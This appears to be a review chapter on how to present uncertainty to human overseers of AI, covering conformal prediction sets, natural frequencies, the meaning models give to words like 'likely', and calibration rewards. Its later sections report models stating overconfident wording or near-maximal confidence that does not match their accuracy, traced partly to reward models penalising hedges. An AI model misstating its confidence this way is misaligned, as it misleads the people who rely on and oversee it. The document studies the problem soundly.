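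A dataset may have too few cases to confirm that severe errors are rare. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that builds sets of possible answers to limit severe mistakes in medical imaging, then checks whether there is enough evidence to certify the result. It could certify overall claims at a 5% error rate for COVID-19 scans and a collection of skin images, but nothing at 1%. Ruling out a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 severe cases with no errors, and more if researchers test several claims at once.

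### What happened when people used the sets

The earliest trials couldn't show whether sets of possible answers help people. One from 2022 had only 15 people per group, and Cresswell and colleagues point out that its researchers had picked the images by hand, which invalidates the guarantee about how often the sets include the right answer.

Cresswell and colleagues then ran a larger, preregistered trial with three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences. Participants worked alone, with the model's top three labels, or with a conformal set. The researchers matched the top-three lists and the conformal sets so that both contained the right answer equally often. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and their length varied with the model's uncertainty.

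People given conformal sets were significantly more accurate than people given three labels on all three tasks. The gains were moderate, at about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, and people with sets weren't always faster than people working alone. However, the trial compared groups of people with one another and wasn't designed to show that a person with a set does better than the model's first choice, which was right 83%, 67% and 91% of the time on the three tasks.

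A second large experiment was less favorable to conformal sets. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 people label 16 photographs each from a list of 1,000 possible labels. Participants either had no help or saw the model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people with sets were less accurate than people with the top labels. The sets gave people an advantage on photographs the researchers had badly degraded with effects such as blur and frost.

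The degraded photographs broke the method's assumption that new cases resemble old ones, so the method could not guarantee that the sets would usually contain the right label. They still did, because they grew much longer. The participants did not seem to appreciate the sets' advantage. They were willing to pay about as much for each kind of display and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

The trials probably disagree because they compared sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues did not show people probabilities or the model's ranking of the labels, so only the length of a set indicated how sure the model was. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the ten labels came with probabilities, which were well calibrated for ordinary photographs but badly wrong for degraded ones. Set length also differed, as about 5% of Zhang and colleagues' sets for ordinary photographs had more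 than 100 labels, whereas Cresswell and colleagues' tasks had 10 or 20 labels in total.

If a model's probabilities are reliable, they give the reader more information than a set can. A supervisor can compare a 92% chance with a threshold, but can't do that with a list of two causes. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between a coverage guarantee and a person's goals is unclear for this reason, and that the value of a set depends on the reader's strategy. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme readers, an expert who recognizes the right answer whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If sets of four labels contain the right answer 96% of the time and sets of two contain it 90% of the time, the expert is more accurate with sets of four (96%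 versus 90%), while the guesser is more accurate with sets of two (45% versus 24%).

Long sets can also include answers that an expert would never consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with lists that several experts had made for the same images. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. When there are only two possible answers, a set with both is always right but doesn't narrow the choice. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, advises doctors to read such a set as a sign that the tests haven't settled the question, and to respond with closer monitoring or more tests rather than a change of treatment.

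Seeing alternative answers doesn't necessarily make people more critical of a model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers, which were not a conformal set, to questions where it had low confidence. They adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The list helped them recognize correct suggestions but did not help significantly when the model was wrong, which is when an overseer is most needed.

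Some researchers have tried to improve results by restricting people's choices. In an earlier study by Straitouri and Rodriguez, some participants had to choose from the set while others could give any answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results suggest that the restriction makes people more accurate when the model is well calibrated. But a 95% set omits the correct answer in about 5% of cases, and someone who must choose from the set can't correct those errors, so the rule suits labeling better than oversight. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) instead uses recorded human answers to learn when to show or withhold information such as a set.

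A third option is for the person to go first. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) builds on a method in which the person lists plausible answers and the AI system then revises the list. If the person's list contains the right answer, the system must keep it with high probability. This protects what the person knew before seeing the system's list, but only in the first round. In later rounds, the system's list can influence what the person proposes.

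## When do natural frequencies help?

An overseer sometimes has to work out a probability from other figures. Suppose a company uses an automatic check to flag wrong answers from its customer-service AI. About 2% of the AI's answers are seriously wrong. The check catches 80% of those, but it also flags 10% of the good answers. A supervisor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the answer is wrong.

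It is tempting to say 80%, but the correct figure is 14%. Bayes' rule gives it as follows, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(wrong | flag) = P(wrong) × P(flag | wrong) / [P(wrong) × P(flag | wrong) + P(good) × P(flag | good)]

= (0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.016 / 0.114 ≈ 0.14

The same facts are easier to understand as counts. Of 1,000 answers, 20 are wrong and 980 are correct. The check flags 16 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 correct ones, so 16 of the 114 flagged answers are wrong.

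| Step | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the share of good answers | 100% − 2% = 98% | Not needed |
| Find how many answers are wrong and flagged | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 | 16, already given |
| Find how many answers are good and flagged | 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.098 | 98, already given |
| Add up all the flags | 0.016 + 0.098 = 0.114 | 16 + 98 = 114 |
| Divide | 0.016 / 0.114 = 14% | 16 / 114 = 14% |

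With counts, the supervisor can skip the first three steps, including both multiplications. The supervisor can also ignore the 2% base rate, because the group sizes already reflect it. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (Johnson and Tubau, 2015) describes the same simplification for medical tests.

As in the login example, mistaking 14% for 80% does harm only if the supervisor's threshold for acting lies between the two. Suppose nobody can check the answer, so the supervisor must either send it or withhold it. A wrong answer costs the company 200 if it reaches a customer, and withholding an answer costs 50, so withholding is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds 25% (50/200). A supervisor who misreads 14% as 80% will withhold the answer and lose 50, when sending it would have cost an average of 28 (14% of 200).

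### Which counts keep the base rate

Writing "7 in 10" for 70% does not produce a natural frequency. If a calibrated AI system gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, the supervisor already has the figure they need. They don't have to combine it with a base rate, so "7 in 10" rewords the figure without simplifying any calculation.

Counts can also be reported without the base rate built in. The company could report that 20 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, that the check flags 800 of every 1,000 wrong answers, and that it flags 100 of every 1,000 good ones. These are all frequencies, but each is out of a separate 1,000, so the supervisor still has to multiply. Johnson and Tubau note that researchers on both sides of the debate over natural frequencies agree that such counts are not much better than percentages.

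### How much they help

Doctors make the same mistake as the supervisor. Johnson and Tubau describe a study in which Casscells and colleagues asked physicians how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease, given that the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Only 18% gave the correct answer of about 2%, while 45% answered 95%.

Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed natural frequencies as a remedy in 1995. Jacobs (2021) reproduces one of their problems in *On the Significance of Information*. In percentages, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. In counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 8 of these 10 and for 95 of the other 990. So 8 of the 103 women with positive mammograms, or about 8%,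 have cancer. Across Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's problems, people gave the correct answer 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts.

Natural frequencies can help specialists too. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which 24 experienced physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive screening test had colon cancer. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and the correct figure was about 5%. When another 24 physicians received the same information in natural frequencies, 16 of them got the right answer.

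Later results were usually less impressive. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs combined 226 performance estimates from 35 articles, with 9,611 participants. They estimated that 4% of people solve such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. These figures are predictions for the plainest kind of study, not averages of all the results, which ranged from 0% to 90% correct. Adding a visual aid, such as a tree diagram, raised performance by 22 or 23 percentage points in both formats. Natural frequencies therefore increase the success rate about sixfold, but about three-quarters of people still fail without further help.

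### Why most people still fail

Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined the written calculations of 180 students at a German university, most of them training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem in percentages and another in natural frequencies, and either drew a tree diagram or received one. The researchers worded the frequency question so that students could answer in either format. The students converted the counts into probabilities and calculated with those in 49% of the natural frequency problems, but converted only 18% of the percentage problems into counts.

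| Format of the problem | Correct when students calculated with probabilities | Correct when students calculated with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 13% | 53% |
| Natural frequencies | 9% | 61% |

Weber and colleagues say students switch from counts to probabilities out of habit. German schools teach them to solve such problems with probabilities, and people often stick to a method they know when an easier one is available. The students chose their own method, though, so those who used counts may have been better at the task. But the students training for the most academic type of school were no more likely to calculate with counts, even though they solved 50% of the problems compared with 21% for the rest, which is evidence against that explanation. Habit can't explain all the errors, because 39% of the solutions that stayed with the given counts were still wrong.

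Some readers can't tell what each count refers to. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments in which 4,909 adults worked on problems about medical tests. In the first, 3.4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 1.0% with natural frequencies in the wording of earlier studies, so the counts didn't help. The researchers then rewrote the text without changing any numbers. For example, they replaced "12 of every 15 such women" with a statement that 12 of the 15 women pregnant with a child with Down syndrome would test positive. They introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", which hints that the reader should add the two groups. With similar changes in the first experiment, 11.2% answered correctly.

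Clear wording alone was not enough. In the sixth experiment, only 4.3% of people solved the clearly worded problem when it used percentages, compared with 22.7% when it used natural frequencies.

Few of these people failed because of the arithmetic. In the fifth experiment, 87% could do the sum when the researchers wrote it out, but only 10% could extract it from the text. Participants in several experiments earned 30 or 40 pence for a task of about three minutes, so professional overseers might read more carefully. Even so, "16 of 20" is a poor way to report on the check unless the sentence makes clear that the 20 are wrong answers.

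Skill with numbers also matters. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) gave 346 American college students one problem in each format. One problem was about a prenatal test and the other about drunk driving. They divided the students into two groups by their scores on a numeracy test.

| Group and problem | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
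|---|---|---|
| Higher numeracy, prenatal test | 1% | 27% |
| Higher numeracy, drunk driving | 7% | 31% |
| Lower numeracy, prenatal test | 0% | 7% |
| Lower numeracy, drunk driving | 1% | 10% |

The less numerate students did better with natural frequencies, but at least nine in ten still failed. Chapman and Liu also cite an experiment by Bramwell, West and Salmon, in which natural frequencies helped obstetricians interpret a prenatal test but did not help midwives, pregnant women or the women's companions. Natural frequencies may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need a simpler format.

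### Leaving the calculation to the sender

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by doing the calculation itself. It can report that "of 114 flagged answers, 16 are wrong" instead of giving the supervisor three facts about the check. The supervisor then only has to understand one statement, rather than find the right numbers, add them and divide.

The research supports reducing the number of steps needed to solve a problem. Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that people did better on frequency questions only when the solution took a single step and the data were also in frequencies. According to Jacobs, the success rate in Ayal and Beyth-Marom's experiments fell from 55% with one step to 10% with four.

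Less numerate readers may benefit most from a helpful format when they have nothing to calculate. Chapman and Liu describe a study by Peters and colleagues in which adults compared hospitals by their staffing. Less numerate adults chose better when they saw nurses per 100 patients than when they saw patients per nurse, while the format made little difference to the others. Chapman and Liu found the reverse in their own study. They suggest the results differed because the hospital task only required people to understand the numbers, whereas a Bayesian problem also requires them to calculate.

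Most of the evidence for natural frequencies comes from problems in which people had to calculate the answer themselves. It doesn't show that reporting an already calculated result as "16 of 114" leads to better decisions than reporting it as "14%".

### Two explanations

Researchers disagree about why natural frequencies work. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that people evolved to learn about risks by meeting cases one at a time, an explanation that belongs to a wider approach called ecological rationality. A doctor who remembers 16 sick patients and 98 healthy ones with the same symptom has natural frequencies in mind without calculating a percentage. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and argued that evolution gave people a special mental mechanism for frequencies.

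The rival explanation, nested sets theory, is that natural frequencies help because they make it easy to see which groups lie inside which. The 16 real flags are part of the 114 flags, which are part of the 1,000 answers. If so, any format that shows this structure should help, whether or not it uses counts of cases. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, add that the evolutionary account implies that people process frequencies automatically, while nested sets theory implies that they reason about the groups deliberately.

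One way to compare the theories is to keep the nested numbers but describe a single answer instead of many. For example, a problem could state that an answer has 20 chances in 1,000 of being wrong and that the check would flag it in 16 of those 20. Jacobs reports that Girotto and Gonzalez found similar performance with chances and frequencies, as nested sets theory predicts. But Brase found that frequencies worked better than chances, and that people who interpreted the chances as frequencies did better than those who didn't.

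Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested how much of the benefit comes from easier arithmetic. They shortened the problems so that both formats needed about the same calculation. In the flag example, the shortened version would state that 11.4% of all answers get a flag and 1.6% are both wrong and flagged. Success rose from 16% to 28% with percentages and from 46% to 50% with natural frequencies. Easier arithmetic therefore explains only part of the gap.

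Chapman and Liu argue that their results are hard for the evolutionary account to explain, because evolution shapes the whole species but natural frequencies mainly helped people who were good with numbers. Designers of uncertainty reports don't need to settle the dispute, because both theories support using counts that nest clearly. A tree diagram can show how the counts nest.

### Naming the group

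The number 16 appears in three true statements about the check, and each has a different meaning.

| Count | Percentage | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 wrong answers | 80% | How many of the wrong answers the check catches |
| 16 of 114 flagged answers | 14% | How many of the flags are real |
| 16 of 1,000 answers | 1.6% | How many of all answers are both wrong and flagged |

Readers often choose the wrong reference class, which is the group after "of" in a frequency such as "55 of 555 trips". In Chapman and Liu's driving problem, 100 of 10,000 car trips ended in an accident. The driver was drunk on 55 of those 100 trips and on 500 of the other 9,900, so 55 of the 555 trips with drunk drivers ended in an accident. The most common wrong answer was 55%, the share of accidents that involved a drunk driver. Many others answered "55 out of 10,000", which has the right number of accidents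 but uses all the trips as the reference class.

A count also applies only to cases with a similar base rate. Suppose 10% of the AI's answers about tax are wrong, instead of 2%, and the check still flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of good ones. Of 1,000 tax answers, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 good ones, so 80 of its 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. This is above the 25% threshold for withholding an answer, so a supervisor who relied on "16 of 114" would wrongly send flagged tax answers to customers. The company would need to give separate counts for groups of answers whose error rates differ this much.

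### How counts can mislead

Even a correct count with a clear reference class can give the wrong impression. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, report that people generally see a risk as smaller when it is written as "5%" than as "1 in 20". They also see "1 in 20" as a smaller risk than "10 in 200", apparently because they pay attention to the number of people affected. Peters and colleagues, cited by Chapman and Liu, found that less numerate people rated a risk of "10 out of 100" as larger than one of 10%, while more numerate people rated them the same. A company that switched its warnings from percentages to counts might therefore make supervisors more cautious without making them better informed.

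Changing denominators can also mislead readers, some of whom think "1 in 700" is a larger risk than "1 in 500" because 700 is more than 500. Readers could easily make this mistake with the automatic check, where about 1 in 7 flagged answers are wrong, compared with about 1 in 222 unflagged answers (4 of 886). Using a common denominator, about 140 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000, should make it clear which group needs more attention.

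Schneider and colleagues recommend giving both a percentage and a count, keeping the denominator the same, and describing both outcomes. For the check, a report might say, "14% of flagged answers are wrong. Of every 100 flagged answers, about 14 are wrong and 86 are correct."

### A test on AI output

In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested a count format on people working with an AI system. The 50 participants were mostly young and well educated, and none had training in diagnosing skin cancer. They judged whether each of 15 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After each judgment they saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right about 12 of the 15 photographs, and the participants got no feedback.

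The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. The first showed only the AI's answer, and the second added its raw confidence, such as 82%. The third showed a calibrated percentage instead, which was 72% for the same photograph. The fourth expressed the calibrated percentage as counts: of 100 similar cases, the AI would classify 72 as harmless, and 51 of those would actually be harmless.

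People initially disagreed with the AI in 375 cases and switched to its answer in 53% of them. If they had used the AI's confidence to decide, they should have switched more often when it was high.

| Display | Did people switch more often when the AI was more confident? | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No confidence | No | 8 of 18 cases (44%) |
| Raw percentage | No | 12 of 24 cases (50%) |
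| Calibrated percentage | No | 14 of 23 cases (61%) |
| Calibrated counts | Yes | 12 of 21 cases (57%) |

Only the people who saw counts followed the AI's confidence. The counts also seemed to curb false reassurance. When the AI agreed with a person's wrong answer and the person kept it, confidence rose by an average of 13 points with no display and 10 points with the raw percentage, but fell by 2.5 points with the counts. When people disagreed with the AI and ended up with the right answer, those who saw the calibrated percentage lost 13 points of confidence, while those who saw the counts gained about one. But in these cases, people who saw no confidence figure did just as well as those who saw the counts.

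The counts did not stop people from accepting wrong advice, but the experiment had about 20 cases per display, so it could have missed a fairly large difference. People also didn't feel they understood the counts better than the percentages. Across all displays, people's accuracy rose from 53% before they saw the AI's answer to 67% afterwards, but the AI alone scored 80%.

A display that makes people respond more strongly to high confidence could do harm when the AI is confidently wrong. In one case, the AI classified a melanoma as harmless with a raw confidence of 94%. Before seeing the AI's assessment, 86% of people correctly identified the cancer, but only 46% gave the right answer afterwards.

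The evidence for the counts is also weak because only about a dozen people used each display. The tests of switching treated every case as independent, although each person supplied many, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. The researchers tested each display separately and did not directly compare the counts with the percentages. Calibration had little chance to show a benefit because it changed the AI's confidence by only 8 points on average.

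The counts can also mislead readers. If the AI's 72% is calibrated, 72 of 100 moles with that score are harmless. An AI that always picks the more likely answer would call all 100 harmless and be right about 72. Cao and colleagues' formula instead multiplies by 0.72 twice, as if the AI randomly called 72 of the moles harmless and was right about 51 of those. A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets roughly the right probability, but one who compares 51 with the 100 cases will think the AI is much less reliable than it is.

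The formula also exaggerates differences in confidence. The last number in the display is 36 when the AI is 60% confident and 81 when it is 90% confident, so a gap of 30 points becomes a gap of 45. People may have responded to the AI's confidence because the display exaggerated these differences, not because they found counts easier to understand.

The researchers also mixed up two reference classes. During training, participants learned that 1 in 5 Americans develop skin cancer in their lifetime, and the researchers treated this figure as the base rate for the task. But a person's lifetime risk is not the chance that a particular mole is cancerous. The two figures happened to match because 3 of the 15 photographs showed melanoma, but participants had no way to know that.

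Participants initially called 59% of the photographs cancer, and Cao and colleagues suggest that they were afraid of missing a case. This lowers their accuracy score, but it could be a sensible choice for someone who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary visit to a doctor. Everyone received the same $8 gift card, and the experiment set no penalty for either mistake, so it can't show which display led to better decisions.

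Cao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a frequency format helped people adjust their trust in an AI system but did not make their decisions more accurate. An experiment testing whether counts are better than percentages would have to give both groups the same information. One group could see "72%" and the other "of 100 moles with this score, 72 are harmless", and both would be told how serious each kind of mistake is.

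## Do AI systems mean by "likely" what people mean, and can they be trained to?

Suppose a coding agent calls 100 changes "likely" to be safe, and 50 of them turn out to be safe. If the agent says, when asked, that "likely" means 70%, it is using the word in its ordinary sense but is overconfident. If it says "likely" means 50%, it is well calibrated but uses the word oddly. A supervisor who reads "likely" as 70% overestimates the share of safe changes by 20 percentage points in both cases. A table translating the agent's words into the percentages it means by them would fix the second problem but not the first.

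Researchers have measured both the probability a model assigns to a phrase such as "likely" and how often the model is right when it uses the phrase.

### What number models give for a phrase

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 11 phrases on 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated each phrase ten times from 0 to 100, without seeing it in a sentence. These ratings were then compared with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

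The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and gave probabilities close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher probabilities than people for the other phrases, both positive and negative. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

Most of the other gaps were small. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models averaged about 5 points higher per phrase. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", they were only 1 or 2 points higher. There is only weak evidence that the models are further from people on negative phrases than on positive ones, although the paper's abstract stresses the upward bias for negative phrases. The difference averaged 2.1 points, was only borderline significant, and was no longer significant when the models had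 to explain their answers.

Petridis and colleagues warn that this bias could falsely reassure readers. If an agent uses "unlikely" for a 25% chance of failure and the supervisor takes it to mean 20%, the supervisor will underestimate the risk. But people read phrases differently in sentences than on their own. The Illinois volunteers put "unlikely" at 33% in climate sentences, so a supervisor reading a full report might overestimate the risk instead.

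Earlier work found less agreement. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some phrases but not others. In an article on the technology site Stuff, one of the researchers gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% when a reader would assume 65%. The models' estimates also shifted when the prompt changed from English to Chinese, or from "he" to "she". A developer that publishes a translation table would therefore have to test it separately in each language.

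Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the phrase stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number, and Claude Opus 4.5's were 6.6 points away. A model that always answered 50 would be about 25 points away, and four small models did worse than that. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, once gave an explanation that concluded "impossible" meant a 90% chance.

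These failures could matter when a company uses a cheap model to summarize a stronger model's reports. The stronger model might give a 12% chance of failure, and the summary might replace that number with a phrase that means a different probability. The summarizing model's own assessment of a claim can also affect the summary. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it was attached to a statement they treated as true. People do this too, but the effect was much larger in the models.

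### How often a model is right when it uses a phrase

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, worked out a probability for a phrase from the models' results instead of relying on the models' descriptions of its meaning.

They first asked a model questions with known answers, and told it to work phrases from a list of 115 into its replies. They recorded which phrases each reply contained and whether the answer was right. Each phrase then got an unknown value between 0 and 1, and a reply with several phrases got the average of their values, written c here. A computer adjusted the values to make the following penalty as small as possible on average:

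−z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

Here z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A reply with a high c gets a small penalty if it is right and a large one if it is wrong. For a phrase used on its own, the average penalty is smallest when c equals the share of replies that were right. If "very likely" appeared alone in ten replies and six were right, that value would be 0.6.

Some phrases are too rare for this to work well, so Duan and colleagues added a second penalty, which grows with the squared difference between the values of similar phrases. This pulls the value of a rare phrase toward those of similar phrases.

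The table compares some of the fitted values for GPT-4o, on a set of science questions, with averages from studies of people.

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o, fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

These figures probably shouldn't be taken literally. If they were, the last row would mean that GPT-4o was never right when it called an answer "likely". Every value listed for GPT-4o is a multiple of 1/31, from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which looks more like a rescaled ranking than a set of success rates. The fits are also erratic. For GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" came out at 99.7% and "highly likely" at 0.8%. The models were also instructed to include uncertainty phrases, so a model may have added some just to comply.

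The second penalty may add to the noise, because it measures similarity by shared spelling. If it compares three-letter strings, "likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct strings, so the method would pull two words with opposite meanings together.

The evidence is better for the broader conclusion that what people mean by these phrases is a poor guide to a model's accuracy. Duan and colleagues tested how often the phrases would rank a right answer above a wrong one. With people's values for the phrases, GPT-4o's wording on school mathematics problems did so only 41% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The fitted values raised this to about 60%, so the wording did contain some information about which answers were right.

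Both studies tested GPT-4o, and their results don't contradict each other. Petridis and colleagues asked what a phrase means, and Duan and colleagues measured how often the model was right when it used the phrase. A person can define "very likely" as 85% and still be wrong about half the things they call very likely.

The record also depends on the task. If the agent moves from easy repairs to hard ones, the repairs it calls "likely" to work will probably fail more often, even if it means the same thing by the word. A company that wants to print numbers beside its agent's phrases would need to estimate them from its own tasks, and again whenever the model or the work changes.

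### When the wording and the answers disagree

In two of Duan and colleagues' examples, the confidence that DeepSeek-V3.1 expressed in words did not match how consistently it answered. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, the model gave the same correct answer, to look into sunlight, in all five sampled replies. Yet when it had to include uncertainty phrases, it wrote that it was "not completely confident". The other question was about a man with stomach pain and weight loss. The model gave three different diagnoses across five samples, but wrote that it was "fairly confident" in one of the wrong ones.

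Asking models for a number often doesn't help, because their ratings cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for a percentage give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes earlier research in which stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good the model's explanation was.

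A 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, provides some evidence about why the information in a model's internal activity doesn't reach the stated number. They looked for two patterns in that activity, one that tracks whether the answer is right and one that tracks the confidence the model is about to state. They found both, at right angles to each other, so a change along one doesn't affect the other. The model can therefore represent that an answer is doubtful and still state 95% confidence.

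So a supervisor may face three different figures for the same login change. The agent's samples might agree 60% of the time, it might state 95% confidence, and it might write "likely" in its report, which the supervisor reads as 70%. None of these figures necessarily matches the rate at which such changes succeed.

### Why models learned to sound sure

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found overconfident wording in nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions contained any expression of confidence or doubt. When the researchers asked for such expressions, the models expressed confidence more often than doubt, and 47% of the confident answers were wrong. Of the doubtful answers, 68% were wrong, so the wording did carry some information about accuracy.

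Zhou and colleagues traced the problem to a stage of training in which people choose between two answers. A second system, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the language model then learns to write what the reward model scores highly. The researchers gave one public reward model the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident ones, and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's".

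The human raters were less extreme. Among the choices used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Hedged answers are wrong more often, so some of this difference may come from raters rejecting wrong answers rather than from a bias against hedging. But a model trained on their choices could still learn to drop the hedge instead of correcting the answer.

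The researchers also had people play a trivia game with an AI partner and decide whether to rely on each of its answers or look it up. When the partner's wording matched its accuracy, people made the right choice 97% of the time. When the partner gave five confident wrong answers among the first 20, people made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% later, after the wording had become reliable. When the partner had been too doubtful instead, people's choices recovered fully. Each version had only about 25 players, so these figures are rough.

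More recent models still don't hedge reliably. Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models and found that their wording ranged from perfectly calibrated to misleading, with calibration errors of up to 44%. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined hedging that models produced without being asked.

| | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that contained a hedge | 24.7% |
| Right answers that contained a hedge | 11.1% |
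| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% |

A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but a supervisor who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors.

### Rewarding accurate numbers

Developers often train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer, and changed the reward to

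R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

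The model does best by stating 60%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model does best to state the true probability. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

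Some proper scoring rules would fail here. One is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. If it replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with an even chance of being right, and stated 50%, would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0%. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, which is small enough to remove the incentive to give wrong answers deliberately.

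Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. Some of the paragraphs were missing, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
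| Accuracy, other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, other tasks | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |

The new reward nearly removed the error on the training task, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tasks it halved the error to 21 points, which is still large. In the login example, the agent's 92% was only 4.5 points above the road-gritter's threshold, so a 21-point error could easily reverse the decision.

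Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares the Brier reward with one based on entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is.

Damani and colleagues compared the model's numbers with the right answers but did not test how readers interpreted them. The reward also does not depend on the rest of the text, so a model could learn to state 60% alongside a detailed, confident explanation that might sway a reader more than the number does.

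### Training for the reader

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) added a simulated reader to the training. One model, the speaker, wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions, and a second model, the listener, decided whether to accept each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response and told the listener to ignore its own knowledge, so it had to judge by the phrasing.

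They then ranked the results. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for best, followed by right answers that it rejected. Wrong answers that it accepted ranked last. The speaker learned to prefer the higher-ranked response in each pair.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the model on people, though only five. These readers accepted or rejected answers that the model gave before and after its training. The researchers left out questions that the readers could answer themselves.

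| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

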